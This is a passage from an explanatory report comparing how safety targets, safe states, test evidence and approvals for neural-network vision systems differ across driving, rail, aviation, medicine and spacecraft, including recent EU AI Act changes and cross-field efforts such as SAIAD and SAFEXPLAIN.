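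Backing away from the target also needs planning. If a chaser 10 metres behind the target pushes itself backwards at 20 centimetres a second, it drops into a lower, faster orbit, overtakes the target about 20 minutes later and passes some 260 metres below it. This is harmless if nothing is there, but it would take the chaser underneath a space station. ECSS warns that moving from an unsafe state to a safe one can involve passing through other unsafe states, so planners have to check the abort path over several orbits.

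An unnecessary abort uses fuel and time, but the chaser can usually try again, so mission planners can set the alarm to react to small disagreements as long as there is enough fuel for another approach. This is not an option for a lunar lander, because it cannot wait at a hold point for long without burning fuel. In ECSS's example of a lander that estimates its height, braking too early wastes fuel, while braking too late destroys the spacecraft. ECSS suggests giving a conventional height estimate more weight than the network's as the lander gets closer to the surface.

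## How the requirements differ and where they overlap

A spacecraft can usually try again after a false alarm, but some other systems can't. Differences like this explain much of the variety among the nine cases. Of the systems in the table, only IDx-DR, the mammography software, and Tesla's and Waymo's cars are in regular use. For the rest, the approval column lists who would have to approve a real product.

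| Case | Harm at stake | Form of the target | Safe state | Role of the human | Source of test data | Who approves | When the model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency brake (SMIRK) | Death of a pedestrian, or a crash after ghost braking | Share of images in which the network misses a person | No braking, and the driver carries on | Drives and can still brake | Simulator | Vehicle authority, or the manufacturer itself in the US | Developers repeat the tests |
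| Self-driving fleets | Deaths and injuries on the road | Crashes per mile, compared with human drivers | Controlled stop or handover | Supervises (Uber, Tesla) or is absent (Waymo) | Public roads | Vehicle authority, or the manufacturer itself in the US | Companies update during use, so the mileage spans many versions |
| Eye screening (IDx-DR) | Late treatment and loss of sight | Sensitivity and specificity per patient | No result, and referral to a specialist | Takes the photographs | Clinical trial | FDA, or a certification body in the EU | A protocol states which changes need a new submission |
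| Mammography (MASAI) | Late cancer diagnosis, needless recalls | Interval cancers per 1,000 women, compared with double reading | Standard double reading | Makes the final decision | Randomised trial | FDA, or a certification body in the EU | US manufacturers can agree a change plan in advance |
| Regional train (safe.trAIn) | Deaths on the track or on board | About 1% of obstacles missed | Stopped train | No driver | Real, altered and synthetic images | Railway authority, after an independent assessment | Developers retest, because retraining can cause new errors |
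| Freight train calculation | Deaths on the track, derailment | 10⁻⁷ missed obstacles per hour | Stopped train | No staff on board | Published error rates and assumptions | Railway authority, after an independent assessment | Developers repeat the tests of classes and independence |
| Runway steering (GE) | Loss of the aircraft | Three properties to demonstrate | None while the aircraft is rolling fast | Can override, or is absent | Simulator, one runway | Aviation regulator | Developers repeat both rounds of tests |
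| Landing vision checks | Landing off the runway | Probability that the error stays within a limit | Other instruments, or a climb away from the runway | Depends on the aircraft | Mostly synthetic images | Aviation regulator | Developers recalculate margins and alarm limits |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | Collision, debris, sometimes a crew | Each mission sets its own | Hold point or abort trajectory | Controllers on the ground, in contact only at times | Synthetic and laboratory images | The mission's customer, such as ESA | Engineers run the new network beside the old one first |

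### Converting one target into another

It is tempting to rank the fields by their numbers, but the numbers count different events and divide them by different things.

| Figure | What engineers count | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ (freight train) | Reports of a clear track when an obstacle is there | Hours of operation |
| 10⁻⁹ (large aircraft) | Occurrences of one catastrophic failure condition | Flight hours |
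| 12.8% (IDx-DR's miss rate) | Patients with the disease whom the software clears | Patients with the disease |
| 1 in 100 million (US drivers) | Fatal crashes | Miles |

A failure condition is a dangerous state of the whole aircraft, such as wrong steering on the runway. Its rate includes every cause, from a broken cable to a wrong output from a neural network.

Suppose that a developer wants to turn the freight train's target into a requirement on single images. A camera that takes ten images a second takes 36,000 in an hour, which gives:

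10⁻⁷ / 36,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹² per image

By the rule of three, testers would need about a trillion images without a miss to show this. But that figure is right only if the images are independent and a single miss is enough to cause the hazard. Successive images show the same obstacle in the same light, so a network that misses it once will probably miss it again a tenth of a second later. Most images also show an empty track, so they don't test whether the network can detect an obstacle.

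A single miss does no harm if the network finds the obstacle in the next image and the train still has room to stop. Suppose that an obstacle appears in 20 images before the last moment for braking, and that one detection is enough to trigger the brakes. If a train meets an obstacle every 12 hours, as Gleirscher and colleagues assume, the network can miss one obstacle in 830,000 and still meet the hourly target. If the errors in the 20 images are independent, a miss rate of 50% per image is low enough, because 0.5²⁰ is about one in a million. If a miss in one image always means a miss in all 20, the rate per image can be no higher than one in 830,000, or 0.00012%. Developers cannot tell which rate is closer to what they need until they measure how long misses last.

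The result also depends on how often obstacles appear. The survey of Serbian drivers suggests one obstacle every 3,000 hours. At that rate, the same target would allow one missed obstacle in about 3,300. Gleirscher and colleagues expect the official limit to be no stricter than 10⁻⁷ once the railway standards cover driverless trains.

Aircraft targets allow almost the same failure rate per image as the train's, although they look 100 times stricter. The train's cameras have to work all the time, whereas a landing system may work for only one minute of a two-hour flight. Engineers average the aircraft target over the whole flight, so such a system is allowed to fail in two out of a billion landings. At ten images a second, this is about 3 × 10⁻¹² failures per image.

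The other conversions can mislead. At an average of 30 mph, US drivers have about 3 × 10⁻⁷ fatal crashes per hour, which looks close to the freight train's target. But the train's target covers every missed obstacle, including branches and empty boxes, while the drivers' rate includes only fatal crashes. A clinic that screens four patients an hour with IDx-DR, one in five of whom has the disease, would miss one case about every ten hours. This is a million times the train's rate, but a patient whose disease is missed can still get treatment after the next screening.

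### Whether stopping is safe

The freight train's voter can decide "to the safe side", as Gleirscher and colleagues put it, because braking is normally safer than driving on. In runway steering, if one perception unit calls for a correction to the left and another for a correction to the right, the computer has no safer option to choose.

What developers have to prove depends on whether the system can stop. If it can, they mainly need to show that it detects its own failures in time. A system that cannot stop must also keep working after a failure, so its developers must limit both wrong answers and missing ones. A landing system can reject doubtful images until shortly before touchdown, because the pilot can still break off the approach and climb away. After that, rejecting them no longer leads to a safe state.

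Stopping can also be dangerous, for example when a car stops in a motorway lane with traffic behind it. Requirements therefore need a target for false alarms as well as one for missed objects. Medical requirements always include this second number, as specificity, but the freight train calculation does not.

### Whether a benefit can offset the risk

The FDA accepted IDx-DR's missed cases because the device finds disease in people who might otherwise have had no examination. Aviation and rail normally use passengers' existing level of safety as the baseline. EASA expects its proposed AI rules to "maintain the current level of safety", and railway engineers ask whether a system is at least as safe as the driver it replaces.

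This difference is justified because patients who bear the risk of a missed diagnosis also benefit from the test, whereas a person hit by a driverless train gains nothing from the operator's savings on drivers. Patients can also decline the test, but people at a level crossing have no say in how the train detects them.

A strict rule against any loss of safety can lead to more deaths. Suppose a new system prevents ten deaths a year that inattentive drivers would have caused, but causes one that a driver would have prevented. Weighing benefits against risks, as medicine does, would favour the system, whereas a rule that compared it with a driver hazard by hazard would reject it. The same question arises with driverless taxis if they cause far fewer injuries overall but occasionally crash in a way that no human would.

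The contrast is less sharp in practice. MASAI also compared its procedure with existing care, and it could have passed with a small increase in interval cancers. The current standard of care or safety matters as well as the rule. Many patients with diabetes miss their eye examinations, so a new test can easily improve on current care. Airline passengers are already very safe, so a system with an unknown failure rate is hard to justify.

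### Whether developers can collect evidence before wide use

The IDx-DR trial found 198 people with the disease in about seven months, because roughly one participant in five had it. If a railway met a real obstacle once every 3,000 hours, it would need almost 600,000 hours of operation to meet 198, or about eight months with a hundred trains running day and night. Even if the system detected all 198, the railway could claim with 95% confidence only that the system misses fewer than 1.5% of obstacles.

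Measuring rarer outcomes soon requires impractically large samples. MASAI needed over 100,000 women because fewer than two in 1,000 develop an interval cancer, and even Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to show whether its cars cause fewer deaths. Runway accidents are rarer still, and in space the first real images of a target may come from the mission itself. Developers in these fields cannot count enough outcomes, so they have to base their safety arguments on the design, the data and the process.

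Trials are also easier to justify when someone can correct an error in time. In the IDx-DR trial, specialists graded a second set of photographs of each participant. Railways could include a similar human check by running trials on trains that still have a driver, as long as the network does not control the brakes. Self-driving test cars on public roads depend on their operators to correct errors, which the operator in the Tempe crash did not do.

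### What the fields have in common

Developers in all five fields are expected to state an operational design domain or, in medicine, an intended use. An intended use often includes the operator and the camera, while SMIRK's domain mainly describes the road and what is on it. The German eye-screening results suggest that engineers in other fields should pay more attention to the people and equipment around a network.

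This statement determines which data are representative. A clinical trial can recruit the patients the device is intended for, although it may have to add people at higher risk to find enough cases. Rail, aviation and space engineers more often compile a list of conditions and collect or generate images of each. Engineers in all three fields also test robustness by darkening images, adding noise or flipping bits in memory. The medical trials tested robustness less directly, by letting ordinary staff take the pictures.

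Runtime monitors appear in almost every design. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, reviews early efforts in aviation, driving and medicine and bases certification on two foundations, inherently safe design and error detection during operation. The monitors do different jobs, so evidence that one kind works does little to show that the others do. IDx-DR's checks the quality of a photograph, SMIRK's checks for objects unlike its training images, and the spacecraft's compares an estimate with the laws of motion.

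A structured argument that the system is acceptably safe is standard in driving and rail, and the GE researchers use one for their aircraft. In medicine, the manufacturer's risk analysis and the clinical trial serve much of the same purpose, but the regulator weighs benefits against risks instead of assessing a single safety argument. Monitoring in service is the most widely accepted element. Medical standards, UL 4600, the UN rules for driverless vehicles and the European space handbook all call for it. So far, only the systems in regular use have produced much monitoring evidence.

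### Gaps that recur

Most of the cases do not show how to get from a target for the whole system to a requirement on its network. SMIRK's developers took their 7% figure from elsewhere, the safe.trAIn researchers left most thresholds open, and the GE researchers set no maximum error. Medical trials don't need this step because they measure patient outcomes, which is possible only where those outcomes are frequent enough.

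When another camera, a monitor or a radiologist is supposed to catch a network's errors, the same cause can make both the network and this second check fail. Developers rarely measure how well the second check performs when the network is wrong.

Rail, aviation and space also depend on synthetic images without knowing how far the results apply to real ones. Medicine largely avoids this problem because every patient supplies a real image. Larger datasets leave fewer conditions and hazards unforeseen, but no field can prove that its list of them is complete.

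The gap in how the requirements handle updates has the most advanced remedy, because the FDA lets manufacturers agree changes with it in advance. Elsewhere, manufacturers usually repeat the tests, which is reasonable in a simulator but expensive when the evidence comes from flights or millions of miles of driving.

Valentin also found that research methods were far from meeting certification needs. In its 2020 roadmap, reproduced in that thesis, EASA planned to approve systems that assist or work with people by 2025 and to have fully autonomous commercial flights by 2035. The corresponding rules were still a proposal in September 2026.

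### Two lists in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to several of these fields but treats them differently. It counts an AI system as high-risk if the system is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an outside assessment before sale. Annex I lists the relevant product laws in two sections. SpringLex's unofficial copy, *Annex I List of union harmonisation legislation*, places medical devices in Section A and civil aviation in Section B. Section B also covers cars and railways, and neither section includes a law on spacecraft.

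Manufacturers of Section A products must comply with both the Act and their own product law, as the industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) explains. The Act's requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and monitoring after sale. They set no minimum sensitivity, so the maker of an eye-screening system would still have to choose and justify its own.

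Most of the Act does not apply directly to Section B products. Its articles on data and robustness therefore do not apply directly to a network that detects people on a railway track, but they will apply to one that detects eye disease. When the EU writes new technical rules for aircraft, cars or trains, it still has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. EASA's proposed rules are an example.

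The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed the timetable and some of the rules from 27 July 2026. The deadline for high-risk medical devices is now 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The law firm Cooley points out that companies had been facing deadlines without finished technical standards to show how to comply.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amended instructions for aviation, vehicle and rail rules begin to apply |
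| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for guidelines on combining the Act with Section A product laws |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify where an equivalent product law can limit duties under the Act |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing certification bodies under Section A laws to apply for designation under the Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for medical devices, and new AI requirements for machinery apply |

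Under the law, the separate laws on cars, trains and aircraft will include equivalent requirements "in due course", with no set date. Machinery, which the amendment moved from Section A to Section B, does have a deadline.

Medical devices nearly moved as well. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (December 2025) would have changed their place in Annex I. According to Hogan Lovells' *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, this would have exempted them from most of the Act and avoided the delays of complying with two laws. Parliament went further in March 2026, voting to move every Section A product. EU lawmakers give the opposing argument in the amendment itself, saying that the Act adds to product law by addressing risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour.

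In May, Parliament and the member states agreed to leave medical devices in Section A, according to Gleiss Lutz's *Healthcare and Life Sciences*. Machinery is fully exempt from direct application of the Act, while medical devices get more limited relief, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026). The question is still open because the device rules are being revised separately. In September, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that this revision could still take medical devices out of the Act. Its members have a commercial interest in assessing such devices, but the concern is consistent with the Commission's original proposal. Parliament is due to vote on the revision in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

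Older devices may be exempt from the Act's high-risk duties for years. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. This avoids a sudden withdrawal of working products, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to avoid changing old software. The FDA's change plans, by contrast, make improvements easier.

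The amendment may also help fields that lack real test data. Member states can now allow manufacturers of Section B products to test high-risk AI systems in real conditions. The state must first adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission, and each manufacturer must agree on a test plan with the authorities. A railway could use such tests to collect images of real obstacles, if it also complies with railway law.

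## Why exchange between fields is proposed, and what has carried over

Engineers in rail, aviation and space all lack real images of rare hazards, and most fields have no settled way to turn a target for a whole system into a requirement on its neural network. If the problems are the same, a solution from one field might help in another. The organisers of SAIAD, a series of workshops on safe AI, made this argument when they widened the workshops' subject beyond cars.

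### From automated driving to all domains

The first SAIAD workshop took place in June 2019 at the computer-vision conference CVPR. In *Safe Artificial Intelligence for Automated Driving* (2019), its organisers complained that most researchers were trying to improve performance and neglecting the risk of using a black box in a car. At a later workshop, still about driving, they planned to look at fields such as aerospace and discuss which methods carmakers could use.

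By 19 June 2023, the "AD" in the SAIAD workshop's name stood for "All Domains", as CVPR's *Safe Artificial Intelligence for All Domains* shows. SAIAD's *old workshops* contrasts the earlier editions with this wider scope, which added robotics, aerospace, medicine and rail.

The organisers proposed exchange between fields because they thought it "can stimulate the discovery of new approaches", and because they believed that developers in every field deal with safety at the same stages: specification, choice of data and model, training, testing, monitoring and the safety argument.

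The second reason is well supported, because AMLAS, aviation's W-shaped process and the European space handbook cover most of these stages in a similar order. But developers at the same stage may need very different evidence. For example, IDx-DR's manufacturer could test its software by enrolling patients, but a railway cannot gather enough test data by waiting for people to walk onto the track.

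### What the workshops published

If the exchange had worked as planned, papers from the new fields should have appeared in the proceedings published by the Computer Vision Foundation (CVF). CVF does not sort papers by field, so the table gives this report's own count, based only on titles. A paper counts toward a field if its title names the field or something specific to it, such as traffic signs or skin lesions.

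| Year | Papers | Driving | Medicine | Rail, aviation, space or robotics | No field named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 2024 | 16 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2026 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 49 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 39 |

One of the two medical papers deals with skin lesions (CVF's *Safe Artificial Intelligence for All Domains*, 2023), and the other with deliberate attacks on radiology software (CVF's *Safe Artificial Intelligence for All Domains*, 2026). A looser rule would add four papers on lidar and predicting movement to the driving column, for a total of 12, but the column for rail, aviation, space and robotics would still be empty.

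Titles are a crude measure, because a paper that names no field may be useful in several. CVF's *Safe Artificial Intelligence for All Domains (SAIAD)* (2024) includes a paper on conformal prediction for labelling the pixels of an image. Léo Andéol, who co-wrote it, also worked on the study that used conformal prediction to put a margin around runways. Driving papers can also be relevant to other fields. A survey in CVF's *7th Safe Artificial Intelligence for All Domains* (2025) covers the detection of unfamiliar objects in street scenes, a problem that safe.trAIn could not show it had solved for trains.

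Neither example shows that anyone adopted a method because of the workshops. Talks and conversations may have had more influence than the papers, but they are much harder to trace. The proceedings contain plenty of work on shared problems but little sign that rail, aviation or space engineers brought their own methods to the workshops.

### Aviation as a model for cars

Before SAIAD existed, Borg, Englund and colleagues recommended in *Safely Entering the Deep* (2018) that the car industry learn from aerospace. They combined a literature review with six industry workshops and a survey, in a project led by the institute RISE with Volvo and other Swedish companies.

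The review started with 14 papers on checking safety-critical systems that use machine learning, then added papers they cited and papers that cited them, until it covered 64. Of these, 29 appeared between 2002 and 2007, mostly about neural networks in flight controllers that adapt during flight. Another 25 appeared between 2013 and 2016, mostly about cars. Aerospace engineers therefore began working on the problem about ten years before car engineers.

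Borg and colleagues concluded from this older work that developers should track training data and network structure as carefully as code, specify what the network has to learn, and check it throughout the repeated rounds of training instead of only at the end. Newer guidance for cars, aircraft and spacecraft is similar, although this does not prove that carmakers learned it from aerospace.

The survey gives a reason to doubt that the technical methods would transfer as easily. Forty-nine practitioners answered it in summer 2017, including 20 from the car industry and 14 from aerospace. They rated simulated tests the most promising approach and probabilistic methods the least, although probabilistic methods had been especially popular in the first wave of papers, which came mainly from aerospace. The respondents were not a random sample and none claimed to be a machine-learning expert, so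 their ratings do not show which methods work best.

The old flight controllers also differ from a pedestrian detector in that they kept learning in flight and used measurements of the aircraft's motion rather than camera images. Borg and colleagues presented the transfer as a hypothesis and did not test an aerospace method on a car.

They proposed a safety cage, which RISE and its partners later built into SMIRK. *Safely Entering the Deep* cites an earlier warning that different systems may need different safety cages. SMIRK's results support this warning, because its cage had trouble even with a new kind of clothing on the same simulated road.

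### Methods that moved to a new setting

AMLAS should be easy to use in other industries, because researchers at the University of York wrote it for autonomous systems in general and its six stages are not specific to roads. A railway could keep the stages and the list of required evidence but would have to identify its own hazards, set its own requirements, and prepare its own images and tests. SMIRK, a driving system, is the only one of the nine cases whose developers followed AMLAS, so the cases do not show how well it works outside driving. Other researchers have adapted AMLAS for another kind of machine learning, reinforcement learning, but not for another industry.

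The safe.trAIn partners applied to trains an approach that Willers and colleagues had proposed for cars, based on a list of safety concerns. They used a longer list, and had to adapt the concerns to a regional railway and fit the results into a railway safety case.

The list helped the partners organise their safety argument and see where evidence was missing, including for corner cases and data drift. It did not help them produce that evidence, and TÜV Rheinland found the resulting safety case unconvincing in many respects. Sharing a list also has the drawback that if carmakers overlooked a concern, railway engineers who copied their list would miss it too.

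Rail has also borrowed a standard from driving, UL 4600, which Gleirscher and colleagues combined with the railway standards in their safety argument for an unstaffed freight train. No railway authority has assessed the argument, so it is unclear whether one would accept the combination.

The landing system's corner check has the most direct test results. Valentin and colleagues kept the main idea of satellite integrity monitoring but replaced distances to satellites with the positions of runway corners. The network had to estimate the uncertainty of each position. The check clearly detected the one large error they tested, but it cannot detect errors that leave the runway's shape plausible.

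Pilots already use integrity monitoring with satellite receivers, so this method moved from one aviation instrument to another, not between industries. It still comes closest to what SAIAD's organisers hoped for, because an established idea led to a new check for a neural network.

Researchers sometimes learn how a borrowed method must change only when it fails. Measures designed for road lanes proved unsuitable for railway tracks, so Bätz and colleagues replaced the fixed error in pixels with one set as a share of the track's width. The new measure is suitable for comparing track detectors, but it does not show how accurate a detector must be to be safe.

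### SAFEXPLAIN's car, train and spacecraft

The EU project SAFEXPLAIN developed one approach for three fields from the start. It ran from October 2022 to September 2025, and its partners were the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, RISE and four other companies and research organisations. According to *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, an interim report in the EU's research database CORDIS, the partners built an example with most of the elements the three applications share. They also developed common software to run the applications on the same type of computer.

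The partners distinguished three reasons not to trust a network's output:

- The input differs from the training data, for example when a dog appears in front of a system trained only on people.
- The input looks familiar, but the network still cannot give a reliable answer.
- The image contains too little information, for example because objects overlap.

They also planned different safety designs for networks that only supply extra information, networks that influence how the system manages safety, and networks that carry out the safety function themselves. This division is useful in any field because a network's role determines how much depends on it.

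The shared parts still had to serve different purposes. insideHPC's *BSC’s SAFEXPLAIN Project* (2025) reports that the partners intended the common demonstration to support assisted braking in cars and find anomalies in railway signalling or onboard diagnostics. For the final demonstrations, exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025) defined separate scenarios for each field.

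| Field | Task | Test setting | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Detect lanes and objects, warn of collisions and brake | CARLA driving simulator | A demonstration, described without detection rates |
| Rail | Detect people and obstacles on the track and near the doors | Simulated inputs and outputs | A plan from 2023, with no final report in the EU database's list |
| Space | Estimate a satellite's pose during an approach | Simulated approach | Every deliberately introduced anomaly detected, with no number given |

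In the car demonstration, a learned component finds lanes and objects, a conventional program decides when to brake, and a separate component monitors the quality of perception. SAFEXPLAIN's *DS3.1 Automotive Safety Demonstration* (2025) says the three together enable robust driving with transparent safety monitoring, but its summary gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate.

The rail partner, IKERLAN, planned to simulate sensors and other equipment to avoid buying costly devices, according to AIODP's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023). Simulation is a sensible way to test whether the software components work together, but it provides little evidence about how the system would handle real obstacles unless the simulated images resemble what a train's camera would record. In April 2026, CORDIS's *Safe and Explainable Critical Embedded Systems Based on AI* listed an early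 assessment of the three applications but no final report on them.

The company AIKO led the space application. AIKO's *SAFEXPLAIN* (October 2025) describes a live demonstration in which the team added sensor noise, delayed images and disturbed the network. The system detected each anomaly while another module kept assessing whether docking was feasible.

AIKO's conclusion that explainable autonomy in space is "a deployable reality" goes well beyond this evidence. If the team had introduced ten independent anomalies and the system had detected all of them, that would show with 95% confidence only that the system misses fewer than about 26% of such anomalies. The team also chose the faults itself, and a confident but wrong pose estimate from a clear image might be much harder to detect. AIKO gives no false-alarm rate.

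SAFEXPLAIN therefore offers some evidence that developers can use similar software designs in a car and a spacecraft, but it does not show that test results from one would be valid for the other.

### Shared standards for AI and functional safety

A general standard has helped several fields before. The car industry, for example, adapted IEC 61508 to produce ISO 26262. The adaptation suits cars because the integrity level depends partly on how well a driver can control the situation, a factor that would make little sense for an unstaffed freight train.

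The international standards organisations ISO and IEC have begun to write similar shared guidance for AI. The first document, ISO/IEC TR 5469, appeared in January 2024. It is a technical report, so it gives information and advice but sets no requirements that a developer could claim to have met.

A second document, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a page on the project from the German standards organisation DIN, lists three uses of AI that the document covers. The first is AI inside a safety function, as in SMIRK. The second is a conventional safety function that protects a system containing AI, such as an independent distance check on a spacecraft. The third is AI that helps engineers design, develop or verify a safety function.

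ISO/IEC deleted the document's original project on 6 May 2024 but registered a new Part 1, on requirements, the same day. BSI, the British standards organisation, states that the scope has not changed from the original. According to ISO/IEC, Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft in 2026, and its comment period closed on 11 April.

DIN says that developers should use Part 1 of TS 22440 together with the functional safety standards that apply to them, so TS 22440 will not replace the standards of individual fields. This limits how much it can simplify approval, but it could still give car and railway engineers the same terms and basic requirements for neural networks.

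### Different distances, safe states and approvals

One objection to exchange is that the physical conditions differ too much. A train travelling at 120 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 800 metres to stop, ten times the range at which SMIRK has to recognise people. With the same camera, a person at that distance appears a tenth as tall and covers a hundredth as many pixels. A good result from SMIRK would be almost no evidence that its network could protect people from such a train.

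The problem arises even between similar vehicles. In workshops that Borg and colleagues held, engineers from car and truck manufacturers asked whether images taken from a car could be used to train a truck's network, since a truck's camera sits higher. The objection is therefore strong against reusing networks, data and test results, but weaker against reusing methods if engineers can identify the assumptions that depend on distance or speed. Bätz and colleagues did this when they measured in shares of the track's width instead of pixels.

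The same component can have opposite effects in systems with different safe states. When SMIRK's safety cage rejects an object, the car does not brake. If railway engineers installed the same cage in a train that stops whenever it is unsure, rejecting a construction worker would stop the train and protect him. The train might also stop for every unfamiliar bush. The engineers could reuse the software, but they would have to repeat the hazard analysis and choose new limits for false alarms and misses.

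The corner check has a similar limitation, because its alarm helps little once the aircraft is too low to break off the approach. Anyone who reuses a monitor from another field therefore also needs to show that the new system has enough time and a safe way to respond.

Approvals do not carry over either. The FDA authorised IDx-DR for a particular use with a particular camera, so the authorisation would not cover every other eye clinic, and it would not cover uses in other fields. A safety case that follows UL 4600 does not exempt a railway engineer from the railway standards. None of the transfers has yet led an authority to accept a learned vision system because of evidence from another field.

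This is a good reason not to expect faster approval, but developers can save work without sharing a certificate. The safe.trAIn partners did not have to compile a list of concerns from scratch, and Valentin and colleagues could start from a well-understood test. Assessors can also apply their experience in more than one field, since TÜV companies work on both trains and medical devices. They would still have to judge each system by the rules and evidence of its own field.
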